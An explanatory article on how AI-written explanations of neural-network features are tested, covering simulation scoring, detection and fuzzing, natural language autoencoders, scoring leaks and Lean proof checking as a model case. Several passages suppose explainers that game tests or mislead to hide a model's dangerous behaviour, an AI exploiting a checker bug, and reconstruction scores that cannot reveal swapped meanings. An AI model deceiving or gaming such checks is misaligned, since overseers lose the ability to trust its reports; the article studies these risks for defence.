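# Testing AI-generated explanations of neural networks so that the explainer need not be trusted

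## What it means to check an explanation instead of trusting its author

The designers of a neural network choose its layout and training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well. This leaves people with little idea of how the network works. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and those in the mechanistic branch look inside the network for the steps that turn an input into an output. They might explain, for example, that one part detects the colour blue, or that several parts together copy a name from earlier in the text. AI systems now write many of these explanations, far more than people could check by reading. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that separate true explanations from false ones without having to trust whoever proposed them.

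The *explainer* is the person or AI system that proposes an explanation. The *subject model* is the network under study. A *test* is a fixed procedure that accepts, rejects or scores the explanation.

### Activations, features and circuits

Suppose a language model, a network that continues text, receives the words "On a clear day the sky is" and continues with "blue". Inside the model, each word becomes a long list of numbers, which successive layers of simple units recompute. The number a unit takes on a given input is its *activation*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the simplest kind of explanation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They imagine a single unit, a neuron, whose activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If turning the neuron up or down also shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things,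 they conclude that the neuron corresponds to blue.

Many neurons are messier than that. Barez and colleagues describe studies in which one neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Suppose the blue neuron is also active on legal citations; the label "blue" then covers half of what it does. A common way round the problem is to look for directions, meaning fixed patterns across many neurons. A *feature* is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. If h is the list of activations at some point in the network, the hope is that

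h ≈ z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + … + zₘφₘ

where each φ is a feature, each z measures how strongly that feature is present, and nearly all the z's are zero on any one input. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that learns such a set of features. It computes the z's from h and then rebuilds h from the z's as ĥ. Its training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the squared error of the copy plus a penalty, with weight λ, on the total size of the z's. The penalty drives most of them to zero. If all goes well, the untidy neuron comes apart into a blue feature and a citation feature.

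A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components that, according to an explanation, carries out a behaviour. For the sky sentence, the explanation might be that one component carries information about "sky" and "clear" to the end of the sentence, the blue feature becomes active there, and a later component uses that activity to raise the probability of the word "blue".

A sparse autoencoder does not name the features it finds. Someone has to read the texts on which a feature is active and propose an explanation, such as "the colour blue". That explanation could easily be wrong, because a handful of strongly activating texts can fit several others as well. The feature might respond to the string "blue" wherever it occurs, including in "blue-chip shares", to any colour word, or to talk of the weather.

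Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, or millions for large models, so researchers use language models to label them. In the standard pipeline that Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, a model such as GPT-4 reads a sample of texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a one-line hypothesis, for example that the feature responds to Python code for reading and writing files. Newer systems act as agents that choose their own analysis tools, and some explain whole circuits. Barez and colleagues worry that one explainer's systematic mistake spreads to every feature it labels, whereas human investigators err somewhat independently. They suggest that experts review a random sample of the output, perhaps 5%. For a million features, experts would have to read 50,000 explanations, and the other 950,000 would remain unread.

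### What a pass is worth

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes an interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science, as an exchange in which a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. For example, suppose a prover claims that a matrix C equals A times B, where all three are n by n. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. The verifier can instead draw a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² steps. A correct C always passes, and a wrong C passes at most half the time, whatever the prover knew or intended. The chance that a wrong C passes five independent rounds is therefore at most 1 in 32.

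A test is *sound* if false claims fail it and *complete* if true claims can pass it. Under the classical definition of soundness, no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, and *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) specifies that this includes a dishonest prover. When the checks are random, both properties become probabilistic. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who questions a language model about a claim. They call a review certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Adding checks makes it less likely that a false claim is accepted, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail by accident. If the person mistakenly fails a true claim on one check in a hundred, the claim passes fifty checks only about 60% of the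 time.

How far a reader can trust an explanation that passes a test depends on how often the test accepts false ones. Suppose that one in ten proposed explanations is true, and that a test accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Out of a thousand explanations, it accepts 90 true and 90 false, so an accepted explanation is as likely to be false as true. If the test accepted only 1% of the false ones, about nine in ten accepted explanations would be true.

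Soundness in turn depends on the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a pass to count as evidence. In the matrix example, it contains the verifier's arithmetic, the identity of A and B, and the randomness of r, since a prover who knew r in advance could construct a wrong C that passes. When a language model is the verifier, the trusted base also includes its competence. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one language model challenge another's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, the answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. The paper attributes this to the verifier lacking the knowledge to tell good arguments from bad ones.

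*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) applies these definitions directly to explanations. In it, a classifier called Arthur receives only a piece of the input, chosen by either a helper called Merlin or a saboteur called Morgana. Completeness is the probability that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's pieces. Soundness is the probability that Morgana does not fool Arthur, where the answer "Don't know!" counts as not fooled. The guarantee is limited to classifiers built for this exchange. It concerns which parts of an input support the answer and does not establish what steps an existing network takes internally.

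### Machine-checked mathematics as the model case

Mathematics offers the clearest example of accepting a result without trusting its author. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean is the most popular proof language among mathematicians, and its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Formal proofs used to take years of work. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and half a million lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, at 13 million lines.

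On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and at 17 million lines of Lean it was too long for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They based this on four findings: the formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same raw proof file. Several independent checkers then examined that file. Because it was an inert export, malicious code in the original could not interfere. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,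 recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers took less than half an hour.

No one needed an opinion about Alpöge's honesty or Claude's skill, but everyone still had to trust the checker and the statement.

Lean's official checker is a small program called the kernel, and it has had bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents turned out to be very good at finding them. One response was a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under heavy human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. The compiler and supporting software could still contain errors, so Lean's developers had AI translate con-leche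 into another programming language and now recommend running both versions. Some things must still be trusted, but here the list is short and public, and anyone who doubts an item on it can look for errors.

The statement is the more instructive item, because no checker can confirm that it is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the source of the four criteria, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n ≥ 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The lines still compile, but compiling a statement does not prove it. A proof can also be valid but prove something other than the advertised result. Of about 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main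 theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed would have wrongly concluded that the main theorem had been checked.

A reader who accepts a result because it was verified in Lean has to trust a handful of checkers and one definition, which strangers can inspect, but not the result's author. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes such results but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority, because he has not followed the arguments himself. He is right that a successful check does not give a reader understanding.

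### What an explanation of a network would have to state

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be compared against a definition in Mathlib, but no such definition exists for the claim "this feature stands for blue". Missing information is not the obstacle, because a network is a mathematical object whose weights are all recorded and whose runs anyone can repeat exactly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes complete knowledge of the parts without understanding of the whole as the strange feature of the field. Researchers can prove theorems about what a network outputs, but they have not agreed on which theorem would show that an explanation explains the network.

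Barez and colleagues list what it means to understand a network as one of the field's open problems, and they show why it matters with a case in which experts carefully studied toy networks. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how these networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that covers the two.

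The closest candidate for the missing statement is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the activations it implies at each layer are also close to the network's own, for inputs from some distribution. An explanation can be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. For example, to add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, a person adds 9 and 5, gets 14 and subtracts 12. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned to do this kind of arithmetic with Fourier transforms, that is, by working with waves. The explanation "it adds and takes the remainder" predicts every answer of such a network but misdescribes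 how the network computes it.

The formal definition of explanatory faithfulness leaves some choices open. Someone must choose the input distribution and decide how close a match must be to count as faithful. An English sentence such as "active on the colour blue" doesn't specify exact activations, so someone must also choose a way to convert the words into numbers, and whatever does the conversion must then be trusted too. Sharkey and colleagues advise treating every description as a hypothesis, because faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones. They cite published interpretations that looked convincing but later proved false.

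### Three kinds of explainer

How much these holes matter depends on the explainer. An *erring* explainer tries to be accurate but is sometimes wrong, like a model that is given ten texts about clear skies and writes "weather". A *score-driven* explainer has been selected or trained to score well on the test, so it drifts towards whatever the test rewards, true or not. Barez and colleagues warn that optimising in this way could saturate interpretability metrics without improving understanding. A *misleading* explainer aims to get a false explanation accepted, for instance to hide a dangerous behaviour of the subject model.

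A test that works against an erring explainer can fail against a score-driven or misleading one. Suppose a test accepts 5% of the false explanations an erring explainer typically produces. If a score-driven explainer writes twenty different false descriptions of the same feature, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, and submits whichever scores best, its submission passes about 64% of the time. A misleading explainer that knows the test can search for false descriptions that pass and submit only those, so the 5% figure offers no protection against it. Zhang and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between guarantees that hold for every strategy of the prover and error rates averaged over a set of tasks. Most measured error rates are averages of this second kind.

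In 2026, some Lean users began to have the same worry, that an AI might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of producing a real proof. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has seen no agent attempt this unless asked to. A sound checker makes the explainer's motives irrelevant. Tests of network explanations are not yet sound, so a result against an explainer that makes mistakes does not carry over to the other two kinds.

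Five families of test try to get closer, each by replacing faithfulness with something that a procedure can measure:

- *Prediction scores* measure how well a reader who has only the description, usually another AI model, can predict the activations on new texts.
- *Interventions* change a value inside the network during a run and compare the effect with what the explanation implies, as when researchers insert activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and look for "Rome" in place of "Paris".
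- *Trials with planted ground truth* give the explainer a network into which people have deliberately built a known structure or behaviour, and mark its answer against the truth.
- *Compact proofs* use the explanation to prove a bound on the network's performance far more cheaply than by checking every input.
- *Heuristic arguments* estimate the network's behaviour by deduction, treating quantities as independent until someone supplies a reason not to, and so give up the certainty of a proof.

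## Scoring a description by how well it predicts activations

If a neuron responds to the colour blue, someone who knows only that should be able to predict which words in a new text will activate it. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI turned this idea into an automatic test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model, and then used GPT-4 again to predict each neuron's activations from its description. This prediction step is now called simulation.

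### Simulation

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps for scoring a description by how well it predicts activations. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

1. The researchers run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token. They keep the five excerpts with the highest activations.
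2. The explainer, GPT-4, receives these excerpts as lists of tokens with an activation beside each token, and writes a short description.
3. The scorer, also GPT-4, receives the description and some new excerpts without their activations. It predicts the activation on every token.
4. The researchers compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations, which is the description's score.

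Write aᵢ for the true activation on token i, sᵢ for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages over all the tokens. The score is

ρ = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

A score of 1 means that the predicted and actual activations rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Suppose the text is "a blue door and a red one", and the neuron has activation 8 on "blue" and 0 elsewhere. Given the description "the colour blue", a good scorer predicts these same values, and ρ is 1. Given "colour words", it predicts 8 on both "blue" and "red", and ρ drops to about 0.65. Scale does not affect the score, so a scorer that predicted 4 on "blue" and 0 elsewhere would still get 1.

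The score depends heavily on which excerpts are used in step 3. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain no activation at all, which makes the denominator zero and the correlation undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give another reason for the mixture in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes. A neuron with several unrelated meanings may have no simple description, and Bills and colleagues wanted to know how well the method would work if that problem were solved. The mixture guarantees that there is some activation to predict, but it gives the strongest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

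OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of the model. More than 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, partly because of the neurons themselves. In one layer, where neurons scored 0.147 on average, the team described directions in activation space instead. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulated activations, and repeated the last two steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score rose to 0.718. This was an early sign that directions can be easier to describe than single neurons.

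A poor score is hard to interpret because the description may be wrong, the neuron may have no short description, or the scorer may be too weak to apply a good one. The layout of the prompt can also affect the score. When Lee and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer and replaced the long lists of numbers with plain text plus a list of the strongly activating tokens, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as explainer, the layouts made no significant difference overall.

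### A description that is too broad

High scores have their own problem, which Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, demonstrate with a small example. A neuron is active only on "2000", and the description reads "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is false. The score comes from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. The top five all contain "2000", and the scorer gets that right. Unless "2001" happens to turn up in one of those as well, only a random excerpt can expose the error. If a fraction p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

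1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 0.1%, this comes to about 0.5%, so the false description gets a perfect score 199 times out of 200. A tester would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including at least one "2001".

Even then the penalty is mild. Suppose each of the top five excerpts contains "2000" once, one random excerpt contains "2001" once, and the scorer predicts the same activation for both numbers. The correlation over the ten excerpts' 640 tokens falls from 1 to about 0.91, still well above 0.8.

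Huang and colleagues then checked how accurate the high-scoring descriptions were. They took each description to mean that the neuron is active on the strings that fit it and on no others. From the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, they drew 300 at random and tested both parts of this claim for each. For the first part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, to see whether the neuron was active on it. When they checked these sentences by hand, over 95% were valid. For the second part, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

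*Precision* here is the share of strings fitting the description that activate the neuron. *Recall* is the share of activating strings that fit the description. Precision averaged 0.64, recall averaged 0.50, and F1, their harmonic mean, averaged 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday".

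The descriptions were not worthless, since randomly paired descriptions and neurons had an F1 of zero. But the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so a reader could not have used the score to pick out the better descriptions within this group. That does not make the score useless over its whole range, because every neuron in the sample had already scored 0.8 or more. The audit was also stricter in one respect than simulation, in that it counted the faintest positive activation as fully active. (A separate part of the study asked whether the neurons influence the model's output as described.)

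Choosing some test passages that fit the description, and others that activate the neuron, would expose the error in the example. If half of the passages chosen to fit "years 2000 and 2001" contain "2001", the error is obvious after a few of them.

### Detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding

These results concern single neurons in an old model. Researchers now mostly describe the features of sparse autoencoders, which are active much more rarely than neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue that for such features it matters most to predict whether the feature is active at all, so a description should work as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating passages. Simulation was a poor test of this. EleutherAI, the research group behind most of that work, warned that simulation favours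 recall, so a scorer given a broad description could mark the token "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation.

Paulo and colleagues proposed four scores that are based on activations and take less compute, and a fifth that measures a feature's effect on the model's output. A hypothetical feature that is active on "stop" only where the word means a bus stop can illustrate how the four differ.

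In *detection*, the scorer receives the description and a set of whole passages, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop" only in passages about public transport. If the description is just "the word 'stop'", the scorer will wrongly say yes to "please stop shouting", so detection can expose a description that gives the right word but the wrong contexts. Detection cannot expose the description "public transport", which leaves out the word, because the scorer never has to say where in the passage the feature is active.

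*Fuzzing* tests whether a description identifies the tokens on which a feature activates. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the right ones. The description "public transport" helps less here because it doesn't specify which word should be marked, while "the word 'stop'" can score very well. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, uses a version that marks random tokens in non-activating passages, and these will rarely be the word "stop" in the wrong sense. A description with a high fuzzing score and a low detection score has probably identified the token but missed the context.

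*Surprisal* does without questions. A language model reads a passage x after the description z, and again after a fixed stand-in description z̃. The value of the description for that passage is

V(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃)

which is positive if the description made the passage easier to predict. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher V than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so 0.5 is guesswork. Every token contributes to p, which means that subject matter and exact wording both count, and the scorer doesn't have to follow instructions. In practice this score agreed least with the others, and Paulo and colleagues think their set-up could be improved.

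*Embedding* treats the description as a search query. A small model converts the description and each passage into lists of numbers, which are used to rank the passages by similarity to the description. The score is again the probability that an activating passage ranks above a non-activating one. Because this method is fast, researchers can test many more passages, including those on which the feature is only weakly active, and can set aside bad descriptions before spending money on a closer test.

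The costs below are for 100,000 features with 100 passages each. Except for embedding, they are based on using Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, as the scorer. The last column gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Score | What the scorer produces | Cost | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | an activation for every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
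| Detection | yes or no for each passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | yes or no for each set of marks | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | a probability for each passage | less than simulation | 0.34 |
| Embedding | a similarity for each passage | about $50 | 0.32 |

The lower price for simulation is available only with access to the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not offer. The choice of scorer also affects simulation scores, which were higher on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with Llama. Detection and fuzzing scores were similar for both. The human ratings provide little evidence of whether a description is too broad, because people rated how well it fitted a given text, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full match, and not whether it would wrongly cover other texts.

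Detection would probably not have caught "2000 and 2001" if the non-activating passages were random. Paulo and colleagues tested their design choices with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. With 100 random non-activating passages, the chance that any of them contains "2001" is about 9.5%, up from 0.5%, and one wrong answer in 200 lowers the accuracy by only half a percentage point. Choosing passages better would help more than adding more, and Paulo and colleagues list the selection of non-activating examples as something to refine.

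Their clearest improvement was in how they chose activating passages. They drew ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Descriptions written only from top passages were concise and specific but much less accurate on weaker activations. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too vague. A test that used only top passages would not have shown this difference. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) likewise sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and samples 100 from across them. Human judges also need to see weaker activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues) attributes unreliable crowdsourced results partly to showing people only the highest-activating inputs.

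### Rebuilding the activation from the words

All of these scores need texts on which a feature is active. A newer line of work trains a language model to describe activations directly. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's direction into a language model and trains the model to write the feature's description. It tests the new description by comparing it with an existing one. On a strictly filtered sample of unseen features, the default model agreed with the existing description 56% of the time. The existing descriptions came from texts that activate the features, so agreement does not establish that either description is correct.

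*Natural language autoencoders* replace the comparison with a rebuild. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the subject model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations h at one layer and one token, and writes a text z of a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor gets close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

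FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many inputs. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing h̄, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The Anthropic team's autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

One advantage of this test is that nobody needs to know the right description beforehand. Another is that the text concerns what the network represents at one moment, whereas the earlier scores concern a feature's behaviour over many passages. An FVE of 0.7 shows that z carries enough information for this reconstructor to recover most of h. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that it shows nothing more, because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly, just as a shelfmark identifies a library book without describing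 its plot.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can establish what the words mean to a reader. The proof uses any reversible rewriting π of the texts, such as one that swaps "reward" and "penalty" wherever they occur. A new verbalizer writes π(z) instead of z, and a new reconstructor undoes the rewriting before it does anything else, so AR′(π(z)) = AR(z). The rebuilt activations and every score computed from them stay the same, but a person who reads the swapped texts learns the opposite of what the original ones stated.

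Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that their objective does not require readable text. In early runs, some autoencoders drifted into gibberish while the FVE rose. To prevent this, they first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the input texts, then penalised the verbalizer for straying from that style. They also paraphrased the finished texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on ordinary meaning rather than a hidden code in the phrasing, but it does not show that the texts are true.

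*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how false descriptions can be while still predicting activations well, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One autoencoder started from Claude's sincere summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made untrue. After training, the first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even the first autoencoder made few plausible claims, and their share fell from 21% to 7.6% while its reconstructions improved. The second autoencoder probably scored so well because even the untrue summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67.

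In the same experiment, when Claude ended every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the sentence vanished from the verbalizer's texts within 100 training steps. The texts had a length limit, and a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping the reconstructor. This kind of training removes such unhelpful text, but a false claim can still help the reconstructor if it varies with the input in a regular way.

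Claims are more accurate for larger models. For the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, against 24% of claims about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than the Qwen autoencoder's, even though its claims were far more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to check individual claims by deleting each one and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over neighbouring tokens, and confirming important findings by another method. Running the verbalizer on every token is impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, because each activation takes around 500 tokens to describe.

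There is evidence that the texts contain useful information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to state the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from verbalized activations than from the document itself. But after the first 100 training steps, performance on the book periods declined while reconstruction kept improving. The same happened on a test for intermediate steps in mathematics problems.

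They also reduced the number of false claims by adding a language-model judge near the end of training, which rewarded claims that the input text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. When they applied the judge for longer, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge must itself be trusted, and it can only check claims about the input. It has nothing to check against when a claim is about what the network is doing internally, which someone reading only the input could not supply.

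Denamganaï tested both sorts of claim. For conversations with two small models, he wrote a true account of each conversation and several rivals with one or two details changed, then had a language model rank them. When it read only the autoencoder's texts, it closed 12% of the gap between an uninformed ranking and a perfect one for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When it read the conversation instead, it closed at least 92%. For the other sort of claim, he gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then reran them without the hint to learn whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but the autoencoders' texts never mentioned the hint.

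## Whether a high score shows that the description is right

The procedure that scores a description can itself be wrong. It may give a high score when there is nothing to measure, or a different score each time it runs. Researchers have checked for both faults by running the procedure in cases where they know roughly what it should return: with no description, with the wrong description, on a network that has learned nothing, or twice on the same feature.

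### Scores without a description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a simple rule could do at fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, without seeing the description. The rule only counted the marks in each passage. Chen tested it on 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 passages on which the feature is active and five on which it is not. Balanced accuracy is the average of a scorer's accuracy on the activating passages and its accuracy on the non-activating ones, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models that originally scored these runs had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, while Chen's rule reached 0.969.

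The rule works because the scoring code usually marks more tokens in non-activating passages than in activating ones. In an activating passage, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the code marks n tokens at random, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens below the 30% line, so n is usually too high. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones had 1.9. In one run, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so answering "no" to two marks and "yes" to anything else got all 25 passages right.

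Chen supplied the rule with the value of n for each run, which is a considerable hint. A second rule, which did not use n, answered "yes" whenever a passage had fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in its run, and it scored 0.905. Chen had found this rule after looking at the data, so a further test applied it unchanged to 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the rule scored 0.837 and the language models 0.794, a difference well within the margin of error.

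There is a simple limit to how much the marks can give away. Let P₊(k) and P₋(k) be the shares of activating and non-activating passages that have k marks. No rule that sees only the count can have a balanced accuracy above

½ + ¼ Σₖ |P₊(k) − P₋(k)|

In the run with one mark against two, the sum is 2 and the limit is 1. If both kinds of passage have the same distribution of marks, the sum is 0 and counting is no better than guessing. Chen therefore repaired the test by giving each non-activating passage the marks of an activating one. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, scored 0.861 on the old passages and almost the same on the repaired ones, so it had not been relying on the count. The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, is less clear. Gemini accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token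 was unmarked. It may have been using the position of the marks, or those passages may have been harder. Google has since retired the model.

The layout of simulation data can also reveal where a neuron or feature activates. Neuronpedia cuts its 17-token passages around the strongest activation, so 91% of the activating passages peak on the ninth token. Predicting 1 there and 0 everywhere else, without using a description, gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. OpenAI's 2023 files list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. On 400 of those neurons, a rule that ignores the words and predicts 1 throughout the first five excerpts and 0 in the rest gave an average correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule.

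### A rule for reporting scores

Chen proposes to count a score as evidence about a description only if

score(f, e) > S and score(f, e′) ≤ S

Here f is the scorer, e is the description, and e′ is a shuffled description, which belongs to another feature. S is the best score that any rule on a list fixed in advance achieves on the same passages without using a description. The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition because 0.838 is less than 0.969.

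To find out whether a scorer could do better on clean data, Chen took 49 features and cut ten 64-token windows of ordinary web text for each. Five contained an activation peak at a random position and five were random text. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to fixed answer options instead of generating text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the real description, and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one. A baseline that used the best fixed position, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real description and 0.019 with a shuffled one. Both models' scores clearly depended on the descriptions. A stronger baseline, given each window's true average activation but no information about single tokens, scored 0.166. Jev's lead over this baseline was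 not conclusive once Chen corrected for the number of tests.

Papers mostly use the scores to rank features, explainers or sparse autoencoders, and a leak that raises all scores equally does not change the ranking. Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on natural text, but the 49 features ranked similarly on both, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A follow-up experiment traced the difference in level to the length of the windows and found almost no effect from centring the peak. Chen concludes that the level of a score on the stored data is poor evidence about the description, but that nobody has shown the published rankings to be wrong. The rankings have not been shown to be right either, and it is unknown how well the statistical test can detect a distorted one. Chen tried to check this by planting a cue in some of the features, but the cue hardly changed their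 order, so the check was inconclusive.

### Descriptions that are nearly right

The description "years 2000 and 2001" would meet Chen's two conditions even for a neuron that is active only on "2000". It would score higher than any rule about marks or positions, and far higher than a shuffled description. A shuffled control can show that a description is related to its feature, which is a much weaker claim than that it is correct. A control has to use near misses to test for correctness.

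Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, apply this idea to the formulas that turn predictions into a score. In one example, a neuron is active on pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "pet" gets perfect recall and perfect precision. But "animal", which is too broad, also gets perfect recall, and "dog", which is too narrow, also gets perfect precision. Intersection over union divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either. It penalises both kinds of error, so only "pet" gets a perfect score.

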